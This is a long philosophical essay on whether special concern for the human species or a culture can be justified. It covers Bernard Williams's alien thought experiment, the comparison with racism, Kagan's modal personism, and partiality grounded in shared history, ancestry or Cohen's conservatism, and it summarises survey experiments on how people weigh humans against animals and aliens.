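No other species on earth can argue with us, so nobody has had to spell out what loyalty to humanity involves. Williams therefore imagines visitors from space who can reason and live by rules they understand. He complains that films make such meetings too easy by making hostile aliens slimy or metallic and friendly ones furry. In one of his own cases, the aliens are kind but unforgettably disgusting, and they would like to live in close contact with us.

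In Williams's most important case, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and pleasant enough to look at, and they have been much better than we have at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they plan to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, as Basques might over a plan to assimilate them. The resisters would organise under a slogan like "Defend humanity", which everyone would understand. Williams mainly concludes that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have, and that we act on it whenever we give humans special consideration because they are human.

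The collaborators might appeal to principles that any rational being could share. Such principles wouldn't necessarily tell two very different species how to live together. They might at best lead to a non-aggression pact in which the species kept their distance and humans kept their prejudices. If the two species do have to live together, nothing guarantees that the shared principles will protect human peculiarities.

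Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are still fair-minded and know a great deal about our history, conclude that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A person who judges everything by principles shared with the aliens might have to agree. Any reluctance they felt might be one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says the only question that seems to be left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

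Singer answered that he would side with whoever does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could decide to remove humans, but he thought we should accept it if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu replied that self-interest can give people a reason to resist even where morality doesn't. Grau rightly objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone with universal principles could justify resistance morally.

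An impartial person can give a better reply by reversing the roles. Suppose humans were the wise and peaceful ones, and came across a quarrelsome planet whose inhabitants they could painlessly abolish. Most people would find doing so monstrous too. If so, they object in Williams's case to one people killing another without its consent, whether or not the victims are human. A person can accept a constraint against such killing while giving humans and aliens equal weight. The reluctant collaborator can also use the reversal to check for prejudice, since someone who would be just as reluctant on the aliens' behalf is not being partial. A utilitarian who only adds up results has no such constraint, so the case is much more awkward for utilitarians than for impartial people in general.

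### The comparison with racism

Singer argues that "because she's human" is no better a reason than "because she's white". Williams answers that racists rarely offered race alone as a reason. At first they discriminated without explanation, and when someone demanded one, they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans, he says, do so openly, for example when they campaign for human rights, and don't rely on such claims.

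Savulescu thinks this difference is an accident of history. A racist could cite race and stop there, and someone who favours humans could invent a rationalisation about souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove the preference for humans isn't a prejudice. Grau's reading of the lecture is fair, but it concedes most of what Savulescu wanted. A racist who openly favoured his own race for no further reason would be no better than one who offered a rationalisation.

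Williams also points out that oppressed groups of humans come of age when they speak for themselves, which other animals will never do, so humans will always have to act as their trustees. He argues that a white man who thinks the only question about other races is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, but that with animals there is no other question. The student newspaper's report of the lecture, *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (The Daily Princetonian, 2002), presented this as his answer to the charge of speciesism. The argument explains why humans have to make the decisions about pigs, but not why a pig's pain should count for less. Infants can't speak for themselves either, and nobody thinks this allows their guardians to discount their pain.

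*Slandering Speciesism* argues that most people have believed being human is *enough* to give someone our moral status, but hardly anyone has thought it necessary, as the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina suggest. The racial counterpart is the belief that belonging to one's own race is enough, which is harmless because it doesn't exclude anyone else. Racism becomes vicious when people add that members of other races have little claim on them. The distinction is useful, but Singer mainly objects to the corresponding belief that animals have little claim on us.

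### What sort of property is being human?

The comparison with racism is stronger if species is as arbitrary as skin colour, as Jaquet argues in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*. Jaquet holds that species is a merely biological difference, meaning one that implies nothing about the mind, and that we should not give equal interests unequal weight because of such a difference. Jaquet cites a story by Eando Binder in which human pupils torment a teacher from Mars who is just as intelligent and sensitive as a human. The pupils are clearly in the wrong, even though the teacher has a different kind of body.

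Parenthood looks like a counterexample, since it is partly biological and most people think it matters a great deal. Jaquet replies that parenthood matters because of its social side. Suppose an infertile man steals another man's sperm and uses it to have a child with his partner. The thief, not the man he stole from, has special duties to the child.

Savulescu imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we would not be much bothered, and concludes that species can't matter. Grau thinks this doesn't follow, because "human" in ordinary moral talk is not the biologist's term. We would go on regarding the silicon people as human, so Grau concludes instead that the chemistry doesn't matter.

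Grau also borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality and cannot suffer, so mental capacities can't explain why we refuse to eat it. Savulescu points out that doctors sometimes disconnect the feeding tubes of people in a persistent vegetative state, which he takes to show that we value persons and not humans as such. Neither practice settles much, because people may withdraw treatment from someone they still value, and many who would never eat a human corpse would also refuse to eat their dog.

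Grau's ordinary concept of the human escapes the charge of being merely biological, but it may extend beyond our species. If humans are the beings with whom we share a certain kind of life, then a Martian who has taught at the village school for twenty years may have a better claim to be one of us than a human hermit does. Jaquet notes that some humans, such as hermits, live outside any community. A defender can insist that the hermit is still the right kind of creature, but the critic will then ask again why the kind of creature matters.

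### Would it excuse loyalty to any group?

If loyalty to one's species needs no further defence, a racist may claim the same for loyalty to a race. Singer likens this kind of species loyalty to "my tribe, right or wrong". Williams acknowledged the danger, mentioning the lies, coercive rhetoric and violence that often accompany group loyalty. He argued only that loyalty to one's species is a coherent ethical idea, and allowed that its merits are open to debate. Nozick's suggestion that members of any species may favour their own doesn't remove the difficulty, because a racist can also let every race put its own members first.

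*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes, asks which loyalties are acceptable and why, arguing that any departure from equality needs a justification. The question seems reasonable, and Williams does not provide a test for answering it. It is unclear whether shared history, or anything else that grounds loyalty to friends and family, could provide such a test for loyalty to a species.

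Jeff McMahan wrote his doctoral thesis under Williams, who used to tease vegetarians, and for years he assumed that Williams must have good arguments for eating meat. In *Bernard Williams*, a reminiscence, McMahan describes reading the lecture as a profound disappointment. He raises two difficulties:

- Special ties affect our reasons to help much more than our reasons not to harm. A father has a far stronger reason to rescue his own child than a stranger's, but his reason not to kill the stranger's child is hardly any weaker.
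- Ties differ in strength. McMahan thinks that an individual has scarcely more reason to help a compatriot than a foreigner, and he puts membership of the same species at the weak end of the range, next to membership of the same race.

Diamond believes that critics such as Singer and McMahan have misunderstood the lecture, which she connects with Williams's wider criticisms of moral theory. She has a point about the lecture's purpose. McMahan treats it as a defence of meat-eating, whereas Williams says that concern for animals is part of a humane outlook and that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies. But McMahan's two difficulties apply to anyone who uses loyalty to humanity as a reason for treating other beings worse, whatever Williams was trying to defend.

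Williams is less convincing when he suggests that people who reject the preference for humans are themselves relying on a cosmic point of view. The objection in the teaching notes is that a human can judge, from a human point of view, that suffering is bad whoever suffers. Grau accepts that a person may value sentience rather than humanity, but says that person's values have no firmer foundation than anyone else's.

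Savulescu thinks people have a reason to relieve pain whether or not they care about it, because pain is bad. Philosophers call this an external reason. Williams denied that external reasons exist, and held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Grau observes that Savulescu could be right about external reasons and still be wrong about species, since there might also be external reasons for humans to care about humanity.

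Neither side's values need support from the universe, but this does not make the two positions equally good. People who hate suffering because of how it feels already have a reason to care about the suffering of pigs, and they need a further reason to give it less weight.

### Kagan on persons and those who could have been persons

Singer argues from the principle that like interests deserve equal consideration. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Kagan (2015) writes that he long found the charge of speciesism compelling but then began to doubt it. As Jaquet reconstructs it, Kagan's objection depends on what "like" means. If interests are alike whenever they affect welfare equally, the principle seems to have exceptions. Many people think, for example, that an innocent prisoner's misery matters more than the equal misery of a prisoner who committed a horrible crime. If interests are alike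 only when they match in every morally relevant way, the principle has no exceptions, but it doesn't settle whether species is morally relevant, which was the original question.

Singer chose the reading about welfare and answered that punishing the guilty deters crime. Jaquet thinks this doesn't address the intuition, which is about whose misery matters more. Someone could have that intuition even if punishment deterred nobody.

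Kagan also argues that speciesism need not be a mere prejudice, meaning a view people hold on evidence they would otherwise consider inadequate. Director reaches the same conclusion by a different argument in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*. Singer replied in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that he objects to speciesists giving equal interests unequal weight, and that he had never accused them of handling evidence badly. The word "prejudice" can express either accusation, and answering one may not answer the other. A person who still puts humans first after thinking carefully about every argument may be weighing interests unfairly even if their reasoning is sound.

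Kagan doubts that most of us are speciesists. In a lecture described in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he used the example of Superman, who belongs to another species. Nobody thinks Superman matters less than a human. Kagan suggests that we care whether someone is a person, meaning a being who is self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

Yet most people also think that a human with severe cognitive impairments matters more than an animal with similar abilities. Kagan explains this with a view he calls modal personism, on which a being that is not a person but could have been one has a higher status than a similar being that could not. On this view, someone who suffered severe brain damage as a baby has a higher status than an ordinary dog with similar abilities, because only the human could have been a person.

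McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, argues that the boundaries of this category are a problem. Kagan's official definition excludes beings who can still become persons, such as healthy newborns. But it includes infants born without most of their brains, if they could have developed normally, and it is impossible to believe that these infants have a higher status than healthy newborns. If Kagan includes potential persons, a late foetus may matter more than a severely impaired adult. Dogs might qualify too. McMahan imagines a gene sequence that would make a dog's brain grow gradually over several years until the dog was a person. If such a treatment were possible, modal personism would no longer give humans a special status. Kagan is not confident that the view can be adequately defended.

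The view is much clearer about aliens. Intelligent aliens are persons, so they have the same status as we do, and an alien who suffered brain damage in infancy is a modal person, like a human with the same injury. These claims about status are agent-neutral, so they give neither captain a reason to prefer their own town. They count against ranking humans above other persons, but not against a special duty or permission to look after one's own.

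### Other animals or other persons?

The safest version of Williams's claim is that being human is enough for full moral concern, whatever a person's abilities. It fits how people choose whom to rescue from a burning building, and it doesn't require anyone to discount a pig's pain. But as *Slandering Speciesism* concludes, this version does not favour humans over other persons. If extraterrestrials could make agreements with us and answer for their conduct, they would have the same claims on us as any human who can do so. If they also cared about their infants and impaired members as we do about ours, we would have to treat those as equals too. The two species might still differ too much in family life and feeling to live under all the same rules.

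A version based on partiality also survives, but Williams gives it less support. Humans may have a reason, not shared by aliens, to favour other humans, and they can believe this without imagining a cosmic scale or making any other obvious mistake. Jaquet notes that even if Singer weakened his principle to say that equal interests matter equally in themselves, humans might still owe one another special consideration. If McMahan is right, this reason would mainly affect whom to help, and might be weak.

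In principle, this loyalty applies against other persons as much as against animals, since Williams explains it with a case about aliens who are at least our equals. Yet his best reply to the comparison with racism is that animals cannot answer back, which does not cover the aliens, who can. He says himself that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat such visitors would have seriously underestimated the problem. Some reasons for putting humans before pigs also don't depend on loyalty, such as how much a human usually loses by dying. When the others are persons with as much to lose, loyalty is the only justification left for preferring humans, and those persons can ask us to justify the preference.

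A captain who takes the medicine to the human town can tell the aliens, "They are my people." The aliens will understand, because their own captains might say the same. But they can still ask why that loyalty should outweigh fifteen extra years of healthy life. Williams gives the captain no answer, because he never says how much weight the loyalty should have.

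## What could justify special concern for a species or a culture?

"They are my people" is a reason everybody understands when the people are family or friends. Whether it also applies to a species depends on why it is a good reason in those cases. Philosophers have given three main explanations. The reason might come from a person's own deepest commitments, from the value of that person's relationships, or from the importance of the particular people who need help.

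To test these explanations, suppose the medicine would go to one patient in the human town. The patient might be an old friend of the captain's, a fellow citizen the captain doesn't know, or a human from a distant country whom the captain will never meet. In each case, a patient in the alien town needs the medicine just as badly.

### Projects, relationships and individuals

On the *projects view*, we may favour people because our commitment to them is part of who we are. Bernard Williams called such commitments "ground projects". Cottingham similarly argues that people learn what is valuable from inside their own purposes, as a potter comes to value certain clays. This explains why the captain has a reason to help the friend and an alien captain does not have that reason. But the captain has such a reason to help the fellow citizen only if the captain is a patriot, and to help the distant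 stranger only if the captain is devoted to humanity. A human captain devoted to aliens would instead have a reason to favour the aliens.

*Solving the Puzzle of Partiality* objects to the projects view on the grounds that people can have a duty to look after their elderly parents, whereas nobody has a duty to continue a project merely because they have invested a lot in it. The view also gets the motive wrong, since someone who rushes to help a friend is thinking about the friend, not about their own identity. McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, adds that a mother has special duties to her son whether or not she cares about him. If caring more about someone were enough to justify favouring them, racists could easily defend their partiality. The projects view may explain why someone can devote their life to human poetry, but it gives a captain who doesn't much like humans no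 reason to put them first.

Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler defend a *relationships view*, on which a good friendship is valuable for its own sake and its value gives each friend a reason to look after the other. This view doesn't support the racist, because having the same skin colour is not a valuable relationship. Having the same anatomy doesn't seem to be one either, so the captain faces a similar problem. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, Miller (2005) argues that nations do qualify, because national identity is valuable in itself and helps people pursue democracy and social justice together. He requires that the attachment not rest fundamentally on injustice, and he keeps a general duty to respect everyone's human rights. The fellow citizen may therefore have a special claim, but the distant stranger, who shares no institutions with the captain, has a much weaker case.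 Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) acknowledge in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* that Scheffler himself is sceptical about partiality for humanity.

Diane Jeske and Thomas Scanlon hold that "she is my friend" is a basic reason, one that doesn't depend on any further value. If so, someone might also treat "she is human" as a basic reason, as Williams did, but would still need to say which relationships count as basic reasons.

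Um finds it odd to say that a parent's relationship with a child has value apart from what it contributes to their lives, and would place the value in what they do for each other. A toy gorilla means more to a boy if his father thought hard about what he would like and worked to afford it than if it came from an anonymous donor. The captain's help would likewise mean no more to a distant stranger than an anonymous donor's. People who are close also want each other to enjoy helping, so a wife might be disappointed to learn that her husband took no pleasure in making her happy. Um notes that fellow citizens, many of whom never meet, are unlikely to have this mutual concern.

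On Simon Keller's *individuals view*, your reason to help a friend comes from the friend. In his main example, you are on the lower level of a pier with a life preserver, and somebody on the upper level shouts down that someone is drowning, then that it is a good friend of yours, and then that it is Donald. Keller thinks your motive is complete once you know that it is Donald, and that hearing he is inhaling water through his nose would add nothing to it. Keller concludes that your reason to save Donald lies in Donald's own importance. The friendship is only an "enabler", a fact that lets another fact be a reason without being a reason itself. For example, if you promise to drive someone to the airport, the promise is a reason to do it, and the fact that nobody forced you to make the promise is an enabler.

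Um replies that "someone is drowning" is already a good enough reason to throw the life preserver. But you have to mention the friendship to explain why you would throw it to Donald and not to a stranger beside him who matters just as much. This seems right. Keller's view does even less to justify special concern for a species, because the captain never learns the distant stranger's name and knows only that someone needs medicine, which is equally true of the alien.

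Sidgwick's point about the value of love also supports partiality toward friends much better than partiality toward a species. McMahan thinks that even those who suffer most from lack of love would prefer a world where each person has a few others who love them specially over a world where everyone cares equally about everyone.

### A history of doing good together

Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, is more optimistic about justifying partiality within larger groups. He thinks partiality can rest on how much good people have produced together and how much they have interacted in doing so. Two of his examples show why both matter. Former SS soldiers may have spent years together, but their history is evil and does not justify partiality toward one another. A man would have no reason to be partial to a clone of his wife, though the clone might have all her good qualities,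 because he and the clone have no history together.

The captain and the old friend have had close contact and produced much good together. Fellow citizens have mostly never met, but together they may have created something as valuable as a national health service. Hurka thinks producing so much good together can justify some partiality, though less than if they had also been in close contact.

*Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* adds that some relationships give reasons for partiality only in certain contexts or about certain goods, and argues that shared nationality is one of them. A colleague may have a special claim on your help with a deadline but not on your spare room. If the captain's medicine came from the national health service, the fellow citizen might have the first claim to it. If the captain found it floating at sea, their shared health service would be a much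 weaker reason to favor the fellow citizen.

In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu extend Hurka's argument to the whole species. Humans have produced science, art and a good deal of welfare. They also share a biological and cultural history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons, such as self-consciousness and autonomy. Chimpanzees share an earlier part of that biological history, and domestic animals share some of the cultural history, but only humans took part in developing those abilities.

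Humans as a species have a history of producing good together, but it is much weaker than a nation's because they did much of this separately. For thousands of years, people in the Americas and people in Europe did not know of each other, whereas citizens who pay for a health service at least belong to the same scheme. Crops and ideas did eventually spread around the world, and many countries worked together to eradicate smallpox.

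The good also has to outweigh the bad. Pugh and colleagues believe it does for humans, though they note that Schopenhauer thought human existence was some kind of mistake. The SS example shows that harm to outsiders must count, because the soldiers may have treated one another very well. So anyone who appeals to human history as a reason to put humans before pigs has to include what humans have done to pigs.

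Interaction usually gives cultures a stronger claim to special concern than the species has, because members of a culture talk to one another, maintain common institutions and teach one another's children. But cultures' moral records vary more, and a culture that depended on slavery might fail Hurka's test even if humanity as a whole passed.

Neither of Hurka's two conditions involves biology. If the human and alien towns had run a hospital together for two centuries, they would have the right sort of history, and an alien patient might have a stronger claim on the captain than a human from a country that had never dealt with either town. A newly created mind would start with no history, but a baby does too, and nobody expects a baby to do some good before it counts as one of us. If babies join by growing up in a community, an adopted alien could join in the same way. Anyone who would admit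 every human baby at birth but exclude the alien needs to show that ancestry matters.

### The argument from common ancestry

*Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* sets out the argument from ancestry to refute it. The genealogical distance between two individuals is the number of generations up from one to their most recent common ancestor and down to the other. A brother is 2 generations away, a first cousin 4 and a seventh cousin 16. By one estimate, the most distantly related humans alive are fiftieth cousins, 102 generations apart. All other animals are much further away from us.

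The argument has two premises:

- Even the most distant relationship between living humans gives each a substantial reason to look after the other.
- The closest relationship between a living human and any other animal gives no such reason, or a much weaker one.

If closer shared ancestry gives us a stronger reason to help, then every human has a stronger reason to help any other human than to help any animal. Families lend this argument some support, because blood ties do seem to matter there. The argument also covers humans with severe cognitive disabilities, whom arguments based on intelligence tend to leave out.

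Shared ancestry differs from species membership because it comes in degrees. If closer shared ancestry gives us a stronger reason to help, then it gives humans more reason to help a chimpanzee than a parrot, and more reason to help a parrot than an intelligent alien, who is unrelated to us.

The objection starts with a seventh cousin you have never met, who comes to you in serious financial trouble through no fault of his own. A large loan from you would probably rescue him. In a second case, a man called Unrelated comes to you in the same situation. Scientists made him from nonliving material, at a stage like that of a human infant. He entered the adoption system by mistake, and adoptive parents raised him. Nobody alive, including him, knows where he came from. He needs the loan as much as the cousin does, and other people care about him just as much. Do you have a stronger reason to lend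 to the cousin?

The paper's answer is no, and it is hard to disagree. The paper also assumes, plausibly, that a more distant blood tie never counts for more than a closer one. So if a tie at a distance of 16 generations counts for almost nothing, a tie at 102 generations must also count for almost nothing. The first premise is therefore false.

A long-lost brother is a harder case, since many people would feel they owed him more than they owed Unrelated. The paper's explanation is that people benefit greatly from having a few others who put them first, and helping a brother strengthens the social norm that provides this benefit. A norm of slightly favouring thousands of distant relatives would probably bring too little comfort to justify passing over needier strangers. This explanation is less convincing than the cousin case, because many people would still think the brother had a special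 claim even if nobody else ever heard about the loan. But the objection doesn't depend on it, since blood relation may matter between siblings and stop mattering well before seventh cousins.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

People who want their own kind to survive may simply want it to go on existing, apart from any question of whom to help, and may refuse to exchange it for something better. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends this attitude toward valuable things in general. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, used "conservatism" to mean a bias toward keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it.

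He imagines a college that teaches only undergraduates. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, which would also improve the undergraduates' education. An older colleague objects that teaching only undergraduates is part of what the college is. The colleague wants to preserve that identity both because its members care about it and because the college is a valuable creation.

Special concern for a species or a culture could rest on two different reasons. The first is *personal valuing*, where a thing matters because of its relation to us. A family might keep a shabby dining table because a much-loved relative made it. The second is what Cohen calls *particular valuing*, which means valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it with the Great Pyramid. If we could build a more magnificent pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and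 using its site, we might have good reason to leave the old one alone.

Cohen applied both reasons to humanity. He would not want to remove all our bad traits, even envy, because they are part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. In his view, we have reason to preserve human beings because they are valuable, and an additional reason because "they are us".

Only the additional reason is partial. If humanity is worth preserving in the way the Great Pyramid is, then aliens have reason to preserve it too, and humans have the same kind of reason to preserve the aliens. A human captain who cared about particular value might sail to the alien town if no one spoke its language anywhere else.

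Cohen's bias toward existing things has limits. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, treats it as extra value that a thing has because it exists. Suppose something is worth 100 and gets a bonus of 20 for existing. A replacement worth 110 would not justify giving it up, but one worth 130 would.

Bader objects that the replacement worth 110 should also get a bonus once it exists. If that bonus is also 20, the new thing is now worth 130, while the old one was worth only 120. So we should dread the replacement beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. If humanity vanished, its successors could use Cohen's principle to approve of their own arrival.

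The principle also has trouble with bad things. If existing good things deserve a bonus, existing bad things may deserve a penalty. Something with a value of −10 and a penalty of 5 counts as −15, so replacing it with something worth −12 looks like an improvement. Once the new thing exists, it counts as −17, and something worth −14 looks better. Repeating this could lead to misery through a series of apparent improvements.

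Bader suggests that existing things may instead have a status that others must respect. This would avoid adding up value, and it seems closer to what people mean when they say that humanity is irreplaceable. But such respect need not depend on humanity being one's own kind.

Cohen's critics also suspect that he was only describing a common reluctance to change. His remark about envy raises this suspicion, since nobody would want to introduce envy into a species that had never felt it. He could reply that, under his principle, such a species should also stay as it is.

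### "Partiality for humanity"

Pugh and colleagues, who include Williams's critic Savulescu, agree with Williams and Cohen that special concern for humanity can be justified, but they want a justification that a racist could not also use. They therefore base this concern on Hurka's idea of a valuable common history and call it "partiality for humanity."

The argument from partiality toward humanity was developed for *bioconservatives*, people who oppose using technology to enhance human abilities. Many bioconservatives say that human nature is valuable in itself, but it is hard to explain why traits that evolution happened to produce should have such value. Someone who is partial to humanity can instead value these traits because they are ours. They can admit that longer lives or greater intelligence would be an improvement and still have a reason to refuse them.

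Pugh and colleagues argue in their 2016 chapter that reasons of partiality are "lexically inferior" to reasons that come from the value of persons, so partiality matters only when those stronger reasons don't settle the question. In their view, if you can rescue only one being from a burning building, you must save a friendly extraterrestrial who is a person over a permanently unconscious human. If both the human and the extraterrestrial are persons, you may save the human.

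This would not help the captain, because the medicine would do far more good in the alien town, so there is no tie to break. A tie-breaker is a weight only just above 1, and the captain needs a weight of 2.5.

Their other paper also contains a stronger version. If we had to choose between saving humanity and saving an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, Pugh and colleagues think we may still save humanity, at least up to a point, as a person may sometimes save their family when they could do more good elsewhere. That would require a weight well above 1. They never explain how partiality can be so weak in a choice between two patients and so much stronger in a choice between two civilisations. Cohen's bias might explain it, since losing one patient does not end a kind, but they present their view as an alternative to his.

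The proposal also does less for bioconservatives than they might hope:

- The value of persons may count in favour of enhancement. If a few people could soon destroy the world with engineered diseases, we might have strong reason to make humans morally better. Partiality is too weak to forbid it.
- Some enhancements preserve what we care about. Ageing destroys many human abilities, and longer lives would protect them. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) had already argued in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that Cohen's own principle might support enhancements of this kind.
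- Gradual change need not break the common history. A person can remain the same person through a chain of overlapping memories, even if the old woman remembers nothing of the child. In the same way, each generation might stay close to the one before it while the species changed completely.

If this last point is right, partiality gives us reason to resist only a sudden and radical break. This is more plausible than a demand to keep humans exactly as they are, but it offers little reassurance to someone who loves humans as they are now. If our descendants lost music and mercy slowly enough, partiality would give us no reason to resist the change.

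Pugh and colleagues admit that their account is a sketch. They say that if it fails, partiality for humanity may be ordinary speciesism.

### Species, cultures and adopted minds

| Possible ground | A culture | A whole species | An alien or artificial mind brought up among humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal commitment | Common | Less common | Likely in those who raised it |
| Close relationships | With some members | With very few members | Possible with family, friends and colleagues |
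| History of doing good together | Often strong, but records vary | Real but thin | Grows with time |
| Common ancestry | Negligible | Negligible | None |
| Reason to keep what exists | Applies to the culture | Applies to the species | Applies once the mind exists |

The best grounds for helping particular people favour a culture over a species. For keeping a kind in existence, the species has the better claim, because every human culture would disappear with it. But a reason to preserve a culture is not always a reason to put its members first. Fifty speakers of a dying language may deserve special help because there are only fifty of them, and fifty speakers of English would not. (Whether a group may press its own members to keep a culture alive is a different matter.)

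Minds brought up among humans have a surprisingly strong claim to special concern based on relationships. Unrelated has no human ancestors, but he could be somebody's son, friend or fellow citizen, with all the claims those relationships bring. Enhanced children would have those claims too, as well as human ancestors. The claims of an artificial mind with no body would depend largely on its mental life. If Um is right that people who are close want each other to be happy, a machine that wanted nothing could not return a friendship, however fond of it people became. Copying would also be a problem, because a copy of an artificial friend might remember twenty years of someone's company but, like the clone of the man's wife, would not have shared those years with them.

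This changes whom the captain should count as "my people". An alien who grew up in the human town has friends there, and perhaps a share in its hospital, while a woman raised by aliens from birth is connected to humans only by her ancestry and her place in the history of a species she has never lived among. If the captain may favour either of them, it should be the alien.

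## Do people favour their own species, and would they allow others to do the same?

Most people choose to save a human over another creature, even one that is just as intelligent. In *Humans First*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues ran six online experiments with Americans to find out why. After excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks, they had 1,919 participants.

### Equal minds

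Nearly every human is cleverer than nearly every animal, so it is hard to tell whether people favour humans for their species or for their minds. In one experiment, 250 participants read about scientists studying chimpanzees alongside humans with mental impairments. Some members of each species had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and simple plans for the future. Others had lower capacities and acted mostly on impulse. The researchers stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all could suffer equally. Participants then rated these capacities, and the researchers excluded 41 people who rated a chimpanzee at least 5 points out of 100 lower than a human at the same level.

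Next, participants imagined that one individual of each species had a fatal disease and that there was only enough medicine for one. A similar experiment with 253 people added chimpanzees whose minds had been enhanced to equal or surpass a typical human's. In a third experiment, 559 people chose between humans and either monkeys or invented aliens called Atlans.

| The human's rival for help | Save the human | Either, or flip a coin | Save the other |
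|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee, both at the higher impaired level | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Chimpanzee more capable than the impaired human | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Chimpanzee as capable as the human, enhanced minds included | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Chimpanzee more capable than the human, enhanced minds included | 53% | 18% | 29% |
| Atlan from an intelligent species | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Atlan from a species with basic minds | 60% | 32% | 8% |
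| Monkey | 85% | 8% | 6% |

The patients' mental capacities made some difference to participants' choices, though more for animals than for humans. In the first experiment, 48% of participants preferred the more capable patient when two chimpanzees needed the medicine, compared with only 32% when both patients were human.

Caviola and colleagues used the Atlans to test a view popular among philosophers, that severely impaired humans have full moral status because *typical* humans are rational. If people thought this way, they would treat an impaired Atlan better when most Atlans were intelligent. The researchers found no significant difference. The view may still be right, but its defenders can't claim that it explains what most people think.

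All these choices were between one individual and another. They show that many people give humans a weight above 1, but not how far above. A preference that only breaks ties, like the one Pugh and colleagues defend for rescues, could explain most of the answers in cases where the two minds were equal. Nobody asked these participants about a case like the captain's, where the aliens would gain much more than the humans.

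### What should the alien do?

People who save the human might be species-relativists, who would expect an alien to save the alien. Or they might be what Caviola and colleagues call species-absolutists, who believe that humans matter more no matter who is choosing. To distinguish these views, the researchers changed the species of the rescuer.

In one story, an accident traps chimpanzees and impaired humans of similar ability inside a research facility, and a rescuer can bring food to only one group. Of the participants who read about a human rescuer, 79% said he should feed the humans, while 60% of those who read about a chimpanzee rescuer said it should feed the chimpanzees. When the answer scale included a midpoint meaning that both choices were equally right, the average answer about the chimpanzee rescuer was close to it.

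Another 214 people judged rescuers who were either humans or Atlans. This time there was also a second alien species, the Bredlans, and everyone in need was as intelligent as a typical human.

| Who needs help? | A human rescuer should save | An Atlan rescuer should save |
|---|---|---|
| A human and an Atlan | The human 56%, coin 43%, the Atlan 1% | The human 14%, coin 46%, the Atlan 40% |
| A human and a Bredlan | The human 48%, coin 51%, the Bredlan 1% | The human 18%, coin 72%, the Bredlan 10% |
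| An Atlan and a Bredlan | Either, by coin, 95% | The Atlan 45%, coin 48%, the Bredlan 6% |

Of those judging an Atlan, 40% thought it should save its own kind rather than a human. The clearest test of absolutism is an Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan, because neither belongs to its species. Most participants said it should flip a coin, and the share favouring the human was only 8 percentage points higher than the share favouring the Bredlan. This fits Kagan's remark that nobody thinks Superman matters less than a human. Most participants seem to have given intelligent aliens the same moral status as humans, though about half still thought humans should save humans.

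More people wanted the human rescuer to save the human (56%) than wanted the Atlan to save the Atlan (40%). Caviola and colleagues take this to suggest that some people value humans more in an absolute sense. They compare species-relativism to an American saying "America first" while accepting that the French may say "France first", and absolutism to believing that Americans are superior. Religious participants were no more likely than others to be absolutists. Another possible explanation is that some participants, all of whom were human, hoped the human would live without believing that the Atlan had any reason to share that hope.

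These figures probably understate how many people would *allow* aliens to favour their own, because participants were asked whom the rescuer *should* save. Participants who thought an Atlan could save either one had no way to say so, except perhaps by choosing the coin. Each participant also judged only one kind of rescuer, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would apply the same rule to both species.

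People are less willing to harm others for the sake of their own kind than to favour their own kind when choosing whom to help. In the last experiment, 63% would help a human rather than an Atlan, but only 35% would actively harm an Atlan to help a human. For monkeys the figures were 82% and 57%. McMahan's claim that special ties affect helping much more than harming therefore matches common opinion about aliens better than common opinion about monkeys. Part of the gap between helping and harming may come from reluctance to act, since the alternative to harming was doing nothing. Participants rated the minds of typical monkeys and typical Atlans about equally, so Caviola and colleagues suspect a separate bias against animals, though they consider their evidence for it weak.

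### How bad would human extinction be?

Someone who would always save a human over another being might still not care much whether humanity continues. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied concern for humanity's survival with a comparison adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and those participants then said which step was worse, from none to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is uniquely bad should pick the second step, although it adds fewer deaths.

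| Version of the question | British sample choosing the step to 100% | US sample choosing the step to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not humans | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, will have a very long and far happier future | 77% | 67% |

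People were more likely to treat extinction as a special loss when the victims were zebras, which suggests that when the victims are human, most people think first of the individuals and not the species. Their answers changed greatly when survival meant a wonderful future. But in that version happiness and human survival came together, so we can't tell which of them people wanted. Separating the two would require a version in which equally happy aliens or machines inherited the earth.

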